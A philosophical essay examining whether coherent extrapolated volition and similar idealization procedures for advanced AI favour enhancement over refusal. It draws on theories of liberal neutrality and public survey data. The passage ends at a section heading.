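# Designing an idealization procedure neutral between enhancement and refusal

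## Why extrapolated preferences are suspected of favouring enhancement

Idealization, or extrapolation, means working out what a person would want under improved conditions, such as having true beliefs or more time to think. Philosophers have used the idea to explain what makes something valuable for someone. Some researchers have also proposed it as a goal for very capable AI, which would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, rather than on what they now say. The idea is appealing because people often ask for things they would regret getting. But whoever chooses the improvements partly determines the result. Critics press this objection hardest over enhancement, where they suspect that people who refuse it will always turn out to have "really" wanted it.

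Enhancement here means a change that raises a capacity, such as memory, reasoning or lifespan, above what the person would otherwise have. Curing an illness does not count. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen et al., 2026) uses a looser definition that covers medical and biotechnological changes to abilities or bodies "in ways that are perceived as improvements". That wording fits this dispute poorly, because one side denies that the change is an improvement. Age reversal is close to medicine because some people regard ageing as a disease, though *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports that only 9% of 1,000 US adults surveyed for National Geographic saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. It counts as enhancement below because it gives people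 more years than they would otherwise have.

Refusal means a person's decision to go without enhancement, and it covers only that person. Someone can turn down an implant without claiming that her neighbour should too.

### Fred and the two boxes

Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal most directly accused of favouring enhancement. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He begins with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there. The diamond is in box B, and the person helping Fred knows this.

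Yudkowsky describes in several ways what goes wrong if the helper simply hands over box A. Fred will be disappointed, and will predictably wish he had chosen the other box. He wanted the diamond, and box A was only his guess about how to get it. Had he known which box held the diamond, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's actual request his "decision" and the request he would have made with that knowledge his "volition".

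Hardly anyone would object to giving Fred box B. His own goal determines the answer, he differs from the imagined Fred who knows better by only one fact, and he would agree as soon as he saw inside the box. Yudkowsky then describes a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what the code of a safe AI should look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. Different possible future Freds would write different code, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of those later selves. Most of the difficulty over enhancement arises in cases between these two.

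Yudkowsky wanted a goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, without letting its programmers dictate the result. They would give the AI what he calls an initial dynamic, rather than a list of moral principles. He writes that its purpose is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". It would start as a procedure for estimating what humankind as a whole would want, and could then rewrite or replace itself if humankind would want that.

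### The four conditions

Four conditions describe the improved people whose wishes count.

The condition that people *knew more* means that they have true beliefs about the relevant facts, as in the diamond case. Yudkowsky adds that if Fred flatly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but would be indignant to find box A empty, then his volition contradicts itself, and Yudkowsky calls it muddled.

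Yudkowsky first uses *thought faster* to mean having more time to think. In his example, a person plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but given another week to think, she would see and prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He then extends the phrase, arbitrarily by his own account, to cover thinking smarter, including what a person's existing mental processes would do with more computing power or more neurons.

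Yudkowsky illustrates the condition *were more the people we wished we were* with Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The change follows Fred's own ideals. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would see this case as no different from learning which box holds the diamond.

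Finally, the people have *grown up farther together*. People change through contact with one another, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them kinder, rather than model the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell.

When a reader asked how anyone could extrapolate a mind in this way, Yudkowsky answered that the target is an idealized version of what would happen after a set of "volition-extrapolating upgrades on your mind". These would mean inserting new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what her opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. The AI estimates where the upgrades would lead without anyone carrying them out. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the online reference site Arbital, sets a much higher standard. Its imagined people know everything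 the AI knows, think as fast as the AI, know themselves perfectly, and have better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves.

### What the charge is

Two of the four conditions describe enhancements. Thinking with more neurons is an enhancement of reasoning on any definition. Becoming more the person one wished to be can include stronger self-control and altered emotions. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom hopes technology will lift human limitations in mood, energy and self-control, as well as in lifespan, intellect, bodily functioning and the senses. So the person whose verdict on enhancement counts is imagined as already enhanced.

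The charge of favouring enhancement applies more strongly to the condition that gives a person extra neurons than to the one that makes her more the person she wished to be. The extra neurons are added regardless of her wishes. The effect of the other condition depends on what she wishes, so a woman who wants to stay as she is might become a steadier version of herself.

The other two conditions, growing up further and knowing more, can also involve enhancement. Fifty more years of growing up would take a seventy-year-old to 120, an age almost no one reaches. Enough additional knowledge would also require an enhancement, because nobody could know everything Arbital's AI knows with their current brain. Bostrom gives reading every book in the Library of Congress with perfect recollection and understanding as an example of something human brains cannot do.

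A defender of extrapolated preferences can correctly point out that imagining an upgrade to someone's brain does not change it. But the AI then acts on the imagined person's verdict, and the real person lives with the result.

A better defence starts from what opponents could agree on in advance. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared ruining the future, and he resolves to follow that advice himself. He thinks they would tell him to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more and thought faster, since they would expect such a person to escape his errors. Arbital has a similar example, in which two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron but would both accept an AI that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability. Both examples work because neither party objects to the method. Yudkowsky and the programmers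 disagree about religion, but they do not disagree about whether more thinking is good for a mind. People in a dispute over enhancement disagree partly about whether a mind with more neurons is a better judge of how to live, so their agreement on the method can't be assumed.

### The author, the conditions and the results

Transhumanism is a movement that promotes using technology to overcome human biological limits. Calling coherent extrapolated volition transhumanist could mean that its author held transhumanist views, that its conditions contain them, or that its results would follow them. None of these claims entails the next.

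An author with strong views can still write conditions that his opponents would accept, and the al-Qaeda exercise is an attempt to do that. Idealization is also not exclusively a transhumanist idea. Bostrom takes his version from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that something is a value for a person if and only if she would want to want it, were she perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, uses this theory to argue that some posthuman values may already be ours, although we cannot yet appreciate them, which gives the suspicion some basis. Yet in the same essay he writes that some people "prefer to stay the way they are", and that everyone should have the right to choose which enhancements to use, if any. Even a committed transhumanist might therefore write a procedure that leaves refusals intact.

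The step from conditions to results also fails, because an enhanced judge can advise against enhancement. A woman whose reasoning had improved enormously, but who had lost all patience with her oldest friends along the way, might well tell her former self to stay as she was. Perhaps most enhanced minds would recommend enhancement, but there are none to ask. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be more cautious about "yes" than about "no", which makes the results even harder to predict from the conditions.

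A result that favours enhancement also does not show that the procedure used an enhanced judge. If a treatment is much safer than people believe, correcting that belief alone would lead many of them to accept it.

The claim about the conditions matters most to a designer, because the conditions are written down and a designer can change them. Biography can prompt a closer reading but cannot replace one, and the results cannot be observed until someone builds the system.

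### The evidence in the text

The easiest remark for critics to quote is about ageing. Yudkowsky imagines humanity's volition choosing a small set of background rules for the world. His example of a rule already in force is that people age, weaken, lose neurons and die, which he calls "the diametric opposite of what I would prefer". The remark makes his own view of ageing clear, but it is much weaker evidence about the design, because it illustrates a group of ideas that he wants to keep out of the initial dynamic, partly because he considers them guesses and thinks such things are harder to take out than to put in.

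Yudkowsky mentions uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, when he asks whether the programmers should look at the outcome before they let the AI proceed. He argues that the future will horrify people alive today, just as much of the America of 2000 would have horrified an American from 1800. "Maybe everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not," he writes, in a list of possible shocks that also includes the end of private property and the legalisation of rape. He is not proposing any of them, but his reasoning should worry a refuser more than the list itself. He holds that some horror is certain because things will get better, and on that view a person's revulsion at compulsory uploading is not evidence that anything has gone wrong. His safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would inspect the outcome and could stop it.

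By contrast, he advises humanity to "Take it sloooow" after superhuman AI arrives, and adds that readers may call him a neanderthal conservative. Like his dislike of ageing, this advice is a personal opinion and not part of the design, so a reader who discounts one should discount the other.

Yudkowsky's refusal to write the programmers' morality into the AI matters more. He rejects any set of "Ten Commandments", and he will not include a bill of rights because he expects that he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. This keeps a duty to enhance out of the design, but also a right to refuse. Christian Rovner, one of the paper's early readers, wanted individuals to have power "over themselves" whatever the majority's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky replied that building this in would mean making the choice for all humanity. He guessed that the system's successor would contain a bill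 of rights, but the design does not guarantee one.

He acknowledges that this restraint does not remove the programmers' influence: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." On balance, the text does not support the charge that he was planning a transhumanist outcome. But the conditions he sets for extrapolation are still open to the charge of favouring enhancement, because his own explanation of thinking faster mentions neurons. That charge does not depend on his remarks about ageing or uploading.

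### Ruth and Omar

A very capable AI can offer a reasoning implant and age reversal to each of two hypothetical people, Ruth and Omar. Ruth refuses both enhancements and Omar accepts them. Neither wants to decide for the other.

Ruth thinks one patient in ten suffers serious harm, when the true figure is one in a hundred. Omar thinks one patient in two gains a great deal, when the true figure is one in twenty. Both overestimate by a factor of ten, which biases Ruth towards refusal and Omar towards enhancement.

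They also disagree about what makes a life go well. Ruth believes a life should have a natural arc of youth, prime and decline, and that prolonging it would spoil that arc. Omar believes growth has no proper limit, and that stopping at the human one would be a waste.

Ruth objects to any extrapolated self speaking for her, even if a wiser Ruth would take the implant. Omar wants the implant even if a wiser Omar would decline it, and he wants no extrapolated self to overrule him.

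Ruth could give up any one of these grounds and still refuse because of the other two. Correcting her estimate of the risk is like the case of Fred's box, because the AI knows something relevant to a goal she already has. The same is true of correcting Omar's estimate of the benefit. No similar fact shows whether a life ought to have an arc. If the AI predicts that Ruth would drop her belief in a natural arc if she had more neurons, it is relying on the very capacity she declines. A procedure that removes this belief but leaves Omar's belief in limitless growth untouched needs a reason that does not assume he is right.

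Ruth's objection to being spoken for is the hardest to fit into Yudkowsky's scheme. He requires that a person's volition include only the desires she would want it to include, but this lets her exclude particular desires, not decline extrapolation altogether. He also says that the system should replace itself or shut down if people, once extrapolated, would not want their volitions acted on. But that objection would have to come from the extrapolated Ruth, and Ruth denies that this extrapolated self has the authority to speak for her.

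### How many people refuse

The most direct recent count of people who would refuse treatments aimed at ageing comes from Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025), a poll of 755 registered US voters on 5 and 6 March 2025. The firm asked whether people would take new drugs similar to Ozempic, and therapies that target aspects of ageing, if these "were safe, affordable, effective, available to all, and caused no side effects". A quarter said they would not (14% probably and 11% definitely), 60% said they definitely or probably would, and 16% were unsure.

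Because the question rules out the risk that worries Ruth, the quarter of voters who refuse either have other grounds or do not believe the assurance. The figure may well be low, because a longevity advocacy group published the poll and respondents were told in the previous question that leading scientists trace nine of the ten leading causes of death to cellular ageing. The treatments are also milder than age reversal. Many respondents to the National Geographic survey agree with Omar, with 42% willing to take a daily pill to reprogram their cells if US regulators approved it and 61% willing to pause their biological age at a chosen year.

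Implants meet far more resistance. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) found that 78% of US adults would not want a computer chip in their brain that let them process information better, while 20% would. The survey sampled 10,260 adults, according to Vanian's *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (2022). YouGov later found that 20% of people across 17 countries and territories would consider a brain chip.

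Pew's respondents did not have to assume that the chip was safe, and 78% expected chips to be used before their health effects were fully understood. The refusals therefore mix fear of harm with other grounds. Some of those grounds look like Ruth's belief in a natural arc. 63% agreed that widespread use "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross", including 81% of the highly religious and half of the least religious. Respondents' views on decision-making are directly relevant to the condition of thinking faster. Only 24% expected widespread use of the chips to improve people's judgement and decision-making, while 42% expected no change and 31% expected worse decisions.

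A more recent British survey shows how much people's willingness to use a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer, depends on whether it requires surgery. In *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025) asked 806 adults between December 2023 and March 2024 which type they would personally consider using for various purposes. To enhance their cognitive abilities, 390 would consider a non-invasive device, 103 would consider one that required surgery, and 364 (45%) would consider none at all. These answers distinguish people who refuse the enhancement from people who refuse only the surgery. For complete paralysis, only 61 ruled out every device. The researchers recruited mainly through an online panel and two-thirds of the participants were atheists, so the sample does not represent Britain as a whole.

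Experiments in Germany suggest that such refusals reflect more than estimates of risk. Wehrle and colleagues gave 1,142 people written descriptions of brain-computer interfaces that varied in the ability they changed and in their purpose, from restoring a lost ability to exceeding the human range. In their statistical model, moral judgements about a device entirely accounted for the effect of these differences on people's willingness to use it. This kind of model cannot prove that the moral judgements came first, but the result fits Ruth better than it fits Fred.

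How long people say they want to live can depend heavily on the health they are told to assume. *Bridging expectations and science*, a review of longevity treatments, describes a 2016 study in which 65.3% of American respondents preferred to stop at 85 when they had no guarantee of good health. With physical and mental health guaranteed, 79.7% wanted more than 120 years. *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications* (Rosenthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked 2,003 adults in Singapore how long they would want to live if they could keep "both your optimal physical and mental health forever". About 65% chose a lifespan of more than 60 and up to 90 years, and only about 8% wanted more than 120. Rosenthal and colleagues think the difference from the American results may be cultural. In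 Singapore, wanting an ordinary lifespan did not predict refusing treatment.

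## Choosing a standard of neutrality

A designer who wants to favour neither Ruth nor Omar must first decide what would count as favouring one of them. She could examine her own motives, count the decisions the procedure overturns, or compare how it handles each side's views as it runs. A procedure can pass one of these tests and fail another badly.

Political philosophers have long argued over the same choice for states, where the dispute is about conceptions of the good, or views of what makes a life go well, such as Ruth's belief in a natural arc or Omar's in limitless growth. John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin, Charles Larmore and Will Kymlicka have defended versions of the view that a liberal state should be neutral between such conceptions. Richard Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) describes this view as a generalisation of religious tolerance, but Arneson rejects it, as do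 Joseph Raz and George Sher. Many critics of neutrality are perfectionists, who think that some ways of living are better than others and that a state may sometimes encourage the better ones.

An AI acting on everyone's extrapolated wishes would be more like a state than a friend giving advice, because Ruth could not walk away from it. But the comparison is limited, because states mostly hand out money, services and permissions, whereas an extrapolation procedure determines which of a person's beliefs to correct or question.

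### Four kinds of neutrality

Philosophers have usually defined neutrality by either a state's intentions or the effects of its policies. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), splits intentions into aims and justifications, and proposes another kind, neutrality of treatment. The last column of the table adapts his definitions to an extrapolation procedure. An idealizing condition is one of the hypothetical improvements used in the procedure, such as "knows the relevant facts".

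| Neutrality of | A state violates it when | An extrapolation procedure violates it when |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | it adopts a policy in order to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful | the designer includes an idealizing condition in order to make more refusals, or more acceptances, survive |
| Justification | its basic reason for a policy includes a judgement of how good a particular conception is | the designer's basic reason for a condition includes a judgement of how good Ruth's or Omar's ideal is |
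| Effects | a policy makes one conception more or less successful, compared with a suitable baseline, and nothing offsets this for its rivals | a condition changes the balance between refusals and acceptances, and nothing offsets the change |
| Treatment | its policies accommodate some conceptions more than others | the procedure gives one side's conception more help than the other's, or puts more obstacles in its way |

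Neutrality of justification is still the most widely advocated of these, according to De Vries (2020), in *Against hands-on neutrality*.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Patten uses the example of an established church to object to judging a state by its intentions. In the example, legislators do not know whether the majority's religion is true, but they make it official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their aim is a stronger state, and their justification does not mention the religion's merits. The policy therefore counts as neutral whether it is judged by its aim or by its justification, although an official church is about the clearest departure from neutrality there is.

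The same thing can happen in an extrapolation procedure. Suppose a designer has no opinion about natural arcs but wants the public to trust the AI. She knows that most voters in the 2025 Public Policy Polling survey said they would take treatments aimed at ageing, and she expects them to trust a system that favours their view. She therefore makes the extrapolated Ruth defend her belief in a natural arc against every known objection, but lets the extrapolated Omar keep his belief in limitless growth without defending it. Although the designer has not judged either belief, her procedure favours Omar's, as a state favours an established church.

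Intentions of this kind can just as easily disadvantage Omar. A company worried about lawsuits might correct only overestimates of an implant's benefits, because people sue over harm from an implant, not over going without one. Omar would then learn his true chances of benefiting, while Ruth would continue to overestimate the risk.

Coherent extrapolated volition is fairly neutral in its aim, but the complaint about extra neurons concerns their effect on Ruth's refusal, regardless of why Yudkowsky included them.

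### Why counting refusals is a poor guide

Neutrality of effects has the opposite fault, because hardly any policy satisfies it. Patten points out that freedom of speech and the other basic liberties put boring and unpopular ways of living at a disadvantage, since these would keep more followers if the law locked people into them. Liberals do not think this disadvantage calls for compensation.

Correcting a common factual error fails the test in the same way. Suppose that of 100 people offered an implant, 40 refuse, and 20 of those refuse only because they share Ruth's mistaken estimate of the risk. Telling them the true figure cuts the refusals to 20. Correcting Omar's kind of error as well might lead three people who had accepted to refuse, bringing refusals to 23. To restore the original balance, the designer would have to leave 17 people with a false belief that makes them refuse, or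 give 17 others such a belief. Nobody on either side should want that. The correction moved more people one way only because one error was more common than the other.

De Vries offers a similar case about clean air. Perhaps the best way to improve a region's air is to close an airport and plant a forest there. Nature lovers gain and plane-spotters lose, but it would be odd to say that the plane-spotters deserve compensation.

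A defender of neutrality of effects can answer that whether a procedure's effects are unequal depends on the baseline. Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, notes that every policy has unequal effects compared with some alternative, and cites Robert Nozick's argument that a law against rape is not biased merely because it affects men and women differently. If the designer's baseline is what people would say when correctly informed, rather than what they say now, correcting Ruth's estimate has no effect to offset. The correction counts as neutral, but the choice of baseline is open to dispute. A transhumanist could propose a baseline of what people would say with more neurons, and the extra neurons would then look neutral too.

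A standard that rules out nearly every procedure also gives a designer no help in choosing between them. In *Who's afraid of Perfectionist Moral Enhancement?*, Huang makes a comparable objection to an argument against state programmes that would use biotechnology to improve people's morals. Huang argues that if the state's inability to stay neutral between conceptions of the good is enough to rule out these programmes, it may rule out every form of moral enhancement programme.

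Counting results can also miss obvious favouritism. A procedure might correct Ruth's estimate of the risk but leave Omar's estimate of the benefit alone. Ruth still refuses, because she has two other grounds, and Omar still accepts. The totals do not change, so a designer who looked only at them would find nothing wrong.

### Equal treatment and equal results

Patten distinguishes equal treatment from equal results with the example of a public playing field. A local authority has always banned team sports there, but now lets any group sign up to play any sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket. The softball players soon have regular games, while the cricketers still cannot find enough people for a proper match. The authority has treated the two sports equally because it gave both the same rights to the field.

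A designer needs a way to compare what each side receives without looking at who wins. Patten describes a philanthropist who can give two worthy projects the same amount of money or give each whatever amount would bring them closest to equal success. In an extrapolation procedure, the equivalent of the money includes the accuracy of the information each person gets, the time she has to think, the objections she must answer, and how sure the AI must be before it overturns her decision.

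Differences in these things matter even when they don't change any verdicts. Patten imagines a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. He counts this as unequal treatment even if nobody changes their way of life because of it. An AI that needed to be 80% sure before overturning a refusal, but 95% sure before overturning an acceptance, would likewise treat Ruth worse than Omar even if neither figure affected the outcome.

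Patten describes three ways a state can treat conceptions of the good equally, and each suggests something a designer could do. The state can avoid involvement with any of them, as it does when it separates itself from all churches. A designer who followed this approach would let the procedure correct factual errors but leave everyone's ideals alone. The state can also provide things that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service that protects synagogues along with every other building. Similarly, the procedure could provide accurate figures about surgery, which are useful to both Ruth and Omar because both want to avoid serious harm. Or the state can support rival activities individually, building squash courts and swimming pools as well as a skateboard park. If the procedure challenges Ruth's belief in a natural arc, this approach requires a comparable challenge to Omar's belief in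 limitless growth.

The word "comparable" is hard to interpret. Lister observes that giving two groups the same thing does not always treat them equally. A donor who gives identical sums to a school in a rich neighbourhood and one in a poor neighbourhood, for example, has arguably not treated them as equals. Ten hours of discussion with an AI might likewise serve Omar, who can put many of his hopes into numbers, better than Ruth, whose belief about the shape of a life is harder to defend in argument. Patten replied in *Equal Recognition* (2015) that his standard concerns the equal treatment of conceptions of the good, not of persons. That makes the standard more precise, but a designer still cannot work out from it how many hours each conception should get.

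His distinction does help with an objection that matters more here, which is that a procedure could impose one side's ideal on everybody in the name of equal treatment. For example, a designer might give extra neurons to both the extrapolated Ruth and the extrapolated Omar. Patten discusses a town that spends a lot of public money on a lacrosse facility and builds nothing for any other pastime. Anyone may use the facility, so the town does not discriminate between persons, but it favours lacrosse. Giving extra neurons to both Ruth and Omar similarly favours Omar's conception of the good, because he regards them as an improvement and she regards them as the thing she is refusing. Accurate information about risk does not favour either conception in this way.

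### Objections to equal treatment as a standard

Lister suspects that neutrality of treatment depends on neutrality of justification. He argues that the example of the established church shows only that a neutral justification is not enough, and that such a justification might still be necessary. Patten answers that he is interested in the difference between a state that favours one religion and one that avoids favouritism, which exists whatever reasons either state gives. A designer can accept both points by making equal treatment the main test and refusing to defend any condition with the claim that Omar's ideal is better than Ruth's, or the reverse.

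Lister's worry has more force against the baseline. Patten rests his standard on fair opportunity for self-determination, where self-determination means being able to pursue and fulfil the conception of the good that one actually holds. He does not claim that this value is itself neutral, and so he avoids Thomas Nagel's complaint that Rawls's supposedly neutral starting point was really a liberal, individualistic one. Lister asks what would stop a perfectionist from starting with a fair opportunity to flourish instead, and building a view of flourishing into the baseline. In this dispute, a perfectionist designer might define flourishing as developing one's capacities as far as they will go, and then promise to treat Ruth and Omar equally from there.

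Patten answers by pointing to the people who would bear the burden. In Lister's example, a perfectionist judges an economy partly by its opportunities for meaningful work, but some people in that economy would rather have leisure. They could end up with fewer resources and opportunities for the life they want, whether or not they are right to want it. Ruth is in their position. If the baseline assumes that growth is good for her and she never comes to agree, she bears a burden for a benefit she does not receive. Patten's reply is strong as long as some people remain unpersuaded, which Patten thinks is nearly certain because it would take "a small miracle" for a state to convert everyone.

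A very capable AI might be able to overrule every refusal and give people an implant that reliably leaves them delighted to have it. No unhappy refusers would be left to bear the burden. The philosopher Chiara Cordelli has put a case of this kind to Patten, in which a perfectionist policy burdens no third parties. In *Equal Citizenship, Neutrality, and Democracy*, Patten concedes that his argument from fairness does not explain what is wrong with such a policy, and suggests that a separate principle against paternalism may be needed. This gap is small for states but serious for the designer of an extrapolation procedure, because Ruth objects to having someone else decide for her even if she would later be grateful.

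Cordelli also imagines a state that treats everyone equally for religious reasons. Its laws satisfy neutrality of treatment, though she thinks they are not neutral. Patten finds the motive "a little troubling" but would keep the laws, since a charitable observer could justify them by appeal to equality alone. His view seems right for an extrapolation procedure too, if its rules are precise, because Ruth loses nothing when a designer treats her fairly out of religious conviction. Where the rules are vague, the designer's convictions could influence how she interprets them, which is a good reason to check her justifications as well.

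Cordelli also considers a state that honours one religion symbolically without affecting anybody's opportunities. Patten first saw this as a kind of tax on everyone else, and now thinks that people also have a claim to fair access to the state's symbols. An AI that described acceptances of enhancement as "mature" and refusals as "uncorrected" would similarly be honouring one choice over the other, even if it carried out both kinds of decision.

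Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a different standard, neutrality of disposition, which permits a state to favour one side if it would have favoured the other had their situations been reversed. It could support a struggling minority culture, provided it would do the same for the majority culture if that were struggling. Patten replies that a football referee who favours the losing team to make the match more exciting is not neutral, even if he would do the same for the other team if it were behind. He also asks whether a state could promote Catholicism as the true religion, so long as it would promote another that it came to regard as true. Neutrality of disposition would likewise permit what Ruth fears, since a designer could favour acceptance because she believes in limitless growth, provided she would favour refusal if she believed in natural arcs.

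Neutrality of treatment is therefore the best working standard of the four, combined with a check on the designer's reasons and a separate safeguard against paternalism. De Vries rejects it for states, mainly for two reasons. It makes people who dislike sport pay for tennis courts to compensate tennis players for a football field, and compensating everyone would be ruinously expensive. He estimates that a town of 25,000 people that built a $360,000 skateboard park for 1,000 skateboarders would owe other sports players about $5 million. These objections matter less for an idealization procedure, because correcting Omar's error as well as Ruth's does not require anyone outside the dispute to pay, and an AI that can reliably correct one could probably correct the other with little extra work.

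### Which refusals and acceptances the standard covers

Patten excludes from neutral treatment any conception of the good that is hostile to other people's self-determination. Someone who claimed neutral treatment for such a conception would contradict himself, because he would be asking the state to respect his own fair opportunity to live by his values while denying the same opportunity to others. Patten's example is a racist who wants to receive public services in an all-white setting. Ordinary public services do restrict this man's self-determination, but he cannot call the restriction unfair, because it protects the equal citizenship of everyone else.

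By this argument, the standard covers Ruth's refusal and Omar's acceptance because neither wants to decide for the other. It does not cover a demand that nobody use enhancements or that everybody use them. If Ruth's neighbour refuses the implant and also campaigns for a worldwide ban, the procedure should still treat his own refusal exactly as it treats hers. Otherwise he would lose protection for a decision about his own body because of his politics.

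A ban could still be justified on other grounds. If implants made people dangerous to their neighbours, that would be a reason to restrict implants. But the people who want the ban cannot claim that neutrality requires the AI to give their demand the same standing as other people's decisions about themselves.

Patten would also allow the state to exclude worthless conceptions of the good, which he defines as those so lacking in value that people are better off failing to live by them, even if they find nothing better. A designer should leave this exclusion out. Some supporters of enhancement might well say that Ruth is better off failing to live by a belief that will shorten her life by decades, so allowing the exclusion would settle the dispute in their favour in advance.

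Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, even for views that the standard covers. It matters most where religion, morality, family or community is at stake. In those cases, a state should depart from neutrality only for a compelling purpose that it cannot achieve in a less burdensome way. Many refusals probably fall into this class, since some respondents to Pew's survey objected to brain chips on religious grounds.

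The limit on what the standard covers is most open to dispute when other people's enhancement makes an unenhanced life harder to live. Omar does not want to interfere with Ruth. But if most of her colleagues take the implant, her employer may come to expect her to work as fast as they do. If most of her friends reverse their ageing, she will grow old among people who do not, and fewer doctors may know how to look after her. Living a life with a natural arc may, like playing cricket, require other people to do it too.

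Patten recognises this kind of harm. He writes that when some people abandon a way of life, it can become more expensive and less rewarding for those who stay, and he counts this against perfectionist policies that aim to draw people away. He does not think that those who stay have the same complaint when others leave by free choice under fair conditions. On that view, Omar owes Ruth no special justification for accepting, and she has no claim on him to stay as he is. She could still object if the AI had persuaded her friends to leave by a procedure that challenged only their belief in a natural arc.

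Other philosophers would give Ruth more. Denise Réaume argues that a state should presume in favour of equal effects unless that would burden others too much. According to De Vries, Réaume thinks a town might owe its cricketers a "Cricket Appreciation Day" picnic or a match between visiting teams. The equivalent for Ruth might be public support for medicine for the old, or for jobs that do not require an implant. Lippert-Rasmussen objects that equal resources are unfair to people with the bad luck to be born into a small or struggling culture. These views would give Ruth a claim to help with the consequences of Omar's choice, but not a veto over it.

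Patten replies that people in a liberal society often have some indirect control over what they want, and so can reasonably take responsibility for wanting something unpopular. This reply is more persuasive about cricket than about enhancement. A disappointed cricketer can take up softball and remain much the same person, but the obvious way for Ruth to adapt to a world of enhanced people is to accept the changes she has refused.

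## Choosing conditions that do not decide the question in advance

A designer who adopts equal treatment as her standard still has to write the idealizing conditions, and a badly chosen condition can settle the dispute before the AI knows anything about Ruth or Omar. Requiring the extrapolated person to "appreciate the value of a longer life" decides the dispute in favor of Omar, while requiring her to "accept the limits of a human life" decides it in favor of Ruth. Few designers would write conditions this blunt, but a milder one such as "thinks calmly" can have the same effect, depending on which feelings the designer regards as a loss of calm.

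### Procedural and substantive conditions

The blunt conditions are substantive, meaning they require the idealized person to want things that somebody has judged worth wanting. Procedural conditions concern how she forms her preferences, such as whether they fit together or rest on accurate expectations. The difference matters most to subjectivists, who hold that things are good for a person because she favours them, and who therefore can't require her to favour the right things. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, David Sobel (2017) proposes as a test that a procedural condition should not directly rule out any option as something the idealized person could favour.

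The word "directly" is important to this test. Sobel imagines wanting a drink he thinks is gin and tonic but is really petrol and tonic. Presumably nobody who knew what was in the glass would want it. The condition "knows what is in the glass" still passes the test, because it leaves people free to want petrol and they reject it themselves. By the same reasoning, a factual correction would still be procedural even if it led every refuser to accept an implant.

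Sobel admits that the test is easy to pass. A rule that counted only the desires a person has on Tuesdays, while wearing a hat, or on heroin would not exclude any option either. A designer could exploit this by consulting Ruth as she would feel the day after a close friend's funeral, when ten more years seem precious. Ruth could still refuse that day, but the designer has obviously picked it to get a particular result. Sobel therefore also expects a procedure to reveal what the person really cares about, and he dismisses Tuesdays and hats because they have nothing to do with that.

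Sobel adds that people can be wrong about which procedure reveals their real concerns. So on his view, Ruth's denial that an extrapolated self may speak for her would not disqualify a procedure that did reveal her real concerns. His test rules out the most crudely rigged conditions, but a condition that passes it may still treat Ruth and Omar unequally.

### Enoch's challenge

The philosopher David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), argues that subjectivists have no good reason to improve people's desires at all. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out the argument at length before replying to it. It runs roughly as follows:

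1. Improving a judge makes sense when the judge is trying to detect a fact that does not depend on the judgement.
2. Subjectivists deny that there is such a fact about what is good for a person, because on their view her desires make things good for her.
3. They therefore cannot say that they improve her desires to make them better at detecting what is good.
4. No other reason for the improvements fits subjectivism, whose basic idea supports counting the desires people actually have.
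5. The improvements therefore look like repairs, which subjectivists make because actual desires give answers they already think wrong.

Enoch uses the example of a watch to explain why a judge might be worth improving. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge the watch's battery and clean its mechanism. But if the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no point in doing so, since any reading would be correct.

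The claim that no other reason will do is the most vulnerable step, and Enoch defends it by going through the alternatives. Subjectivists might say that idealized desires give more plausible answers than actual ones. Enoch replies that many theories could give plausible answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. David Lewis pointed to ordinary practice, in which people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his objection fails against subjectivists who openly propose to revise ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel points out that many leading subjectivists proposed this.

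In the dispute over enhancement, the equivalent accusation is that a designer began with people's actual answers, disliked the refusals, and added conditions until most of the refusals went away. It is not enough for her to reject subjectivism and reply that a better mind would detect facts about how to live, because Ruth and Omar have no agreed standard for checking whether a life ought to have an arc. If her only evidence that a change improves Ruth's judgement is that it brings Ruth round to Omar's view, the designer is treating the answer she prefers as the correct one.

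### What an accurate forecast can justify

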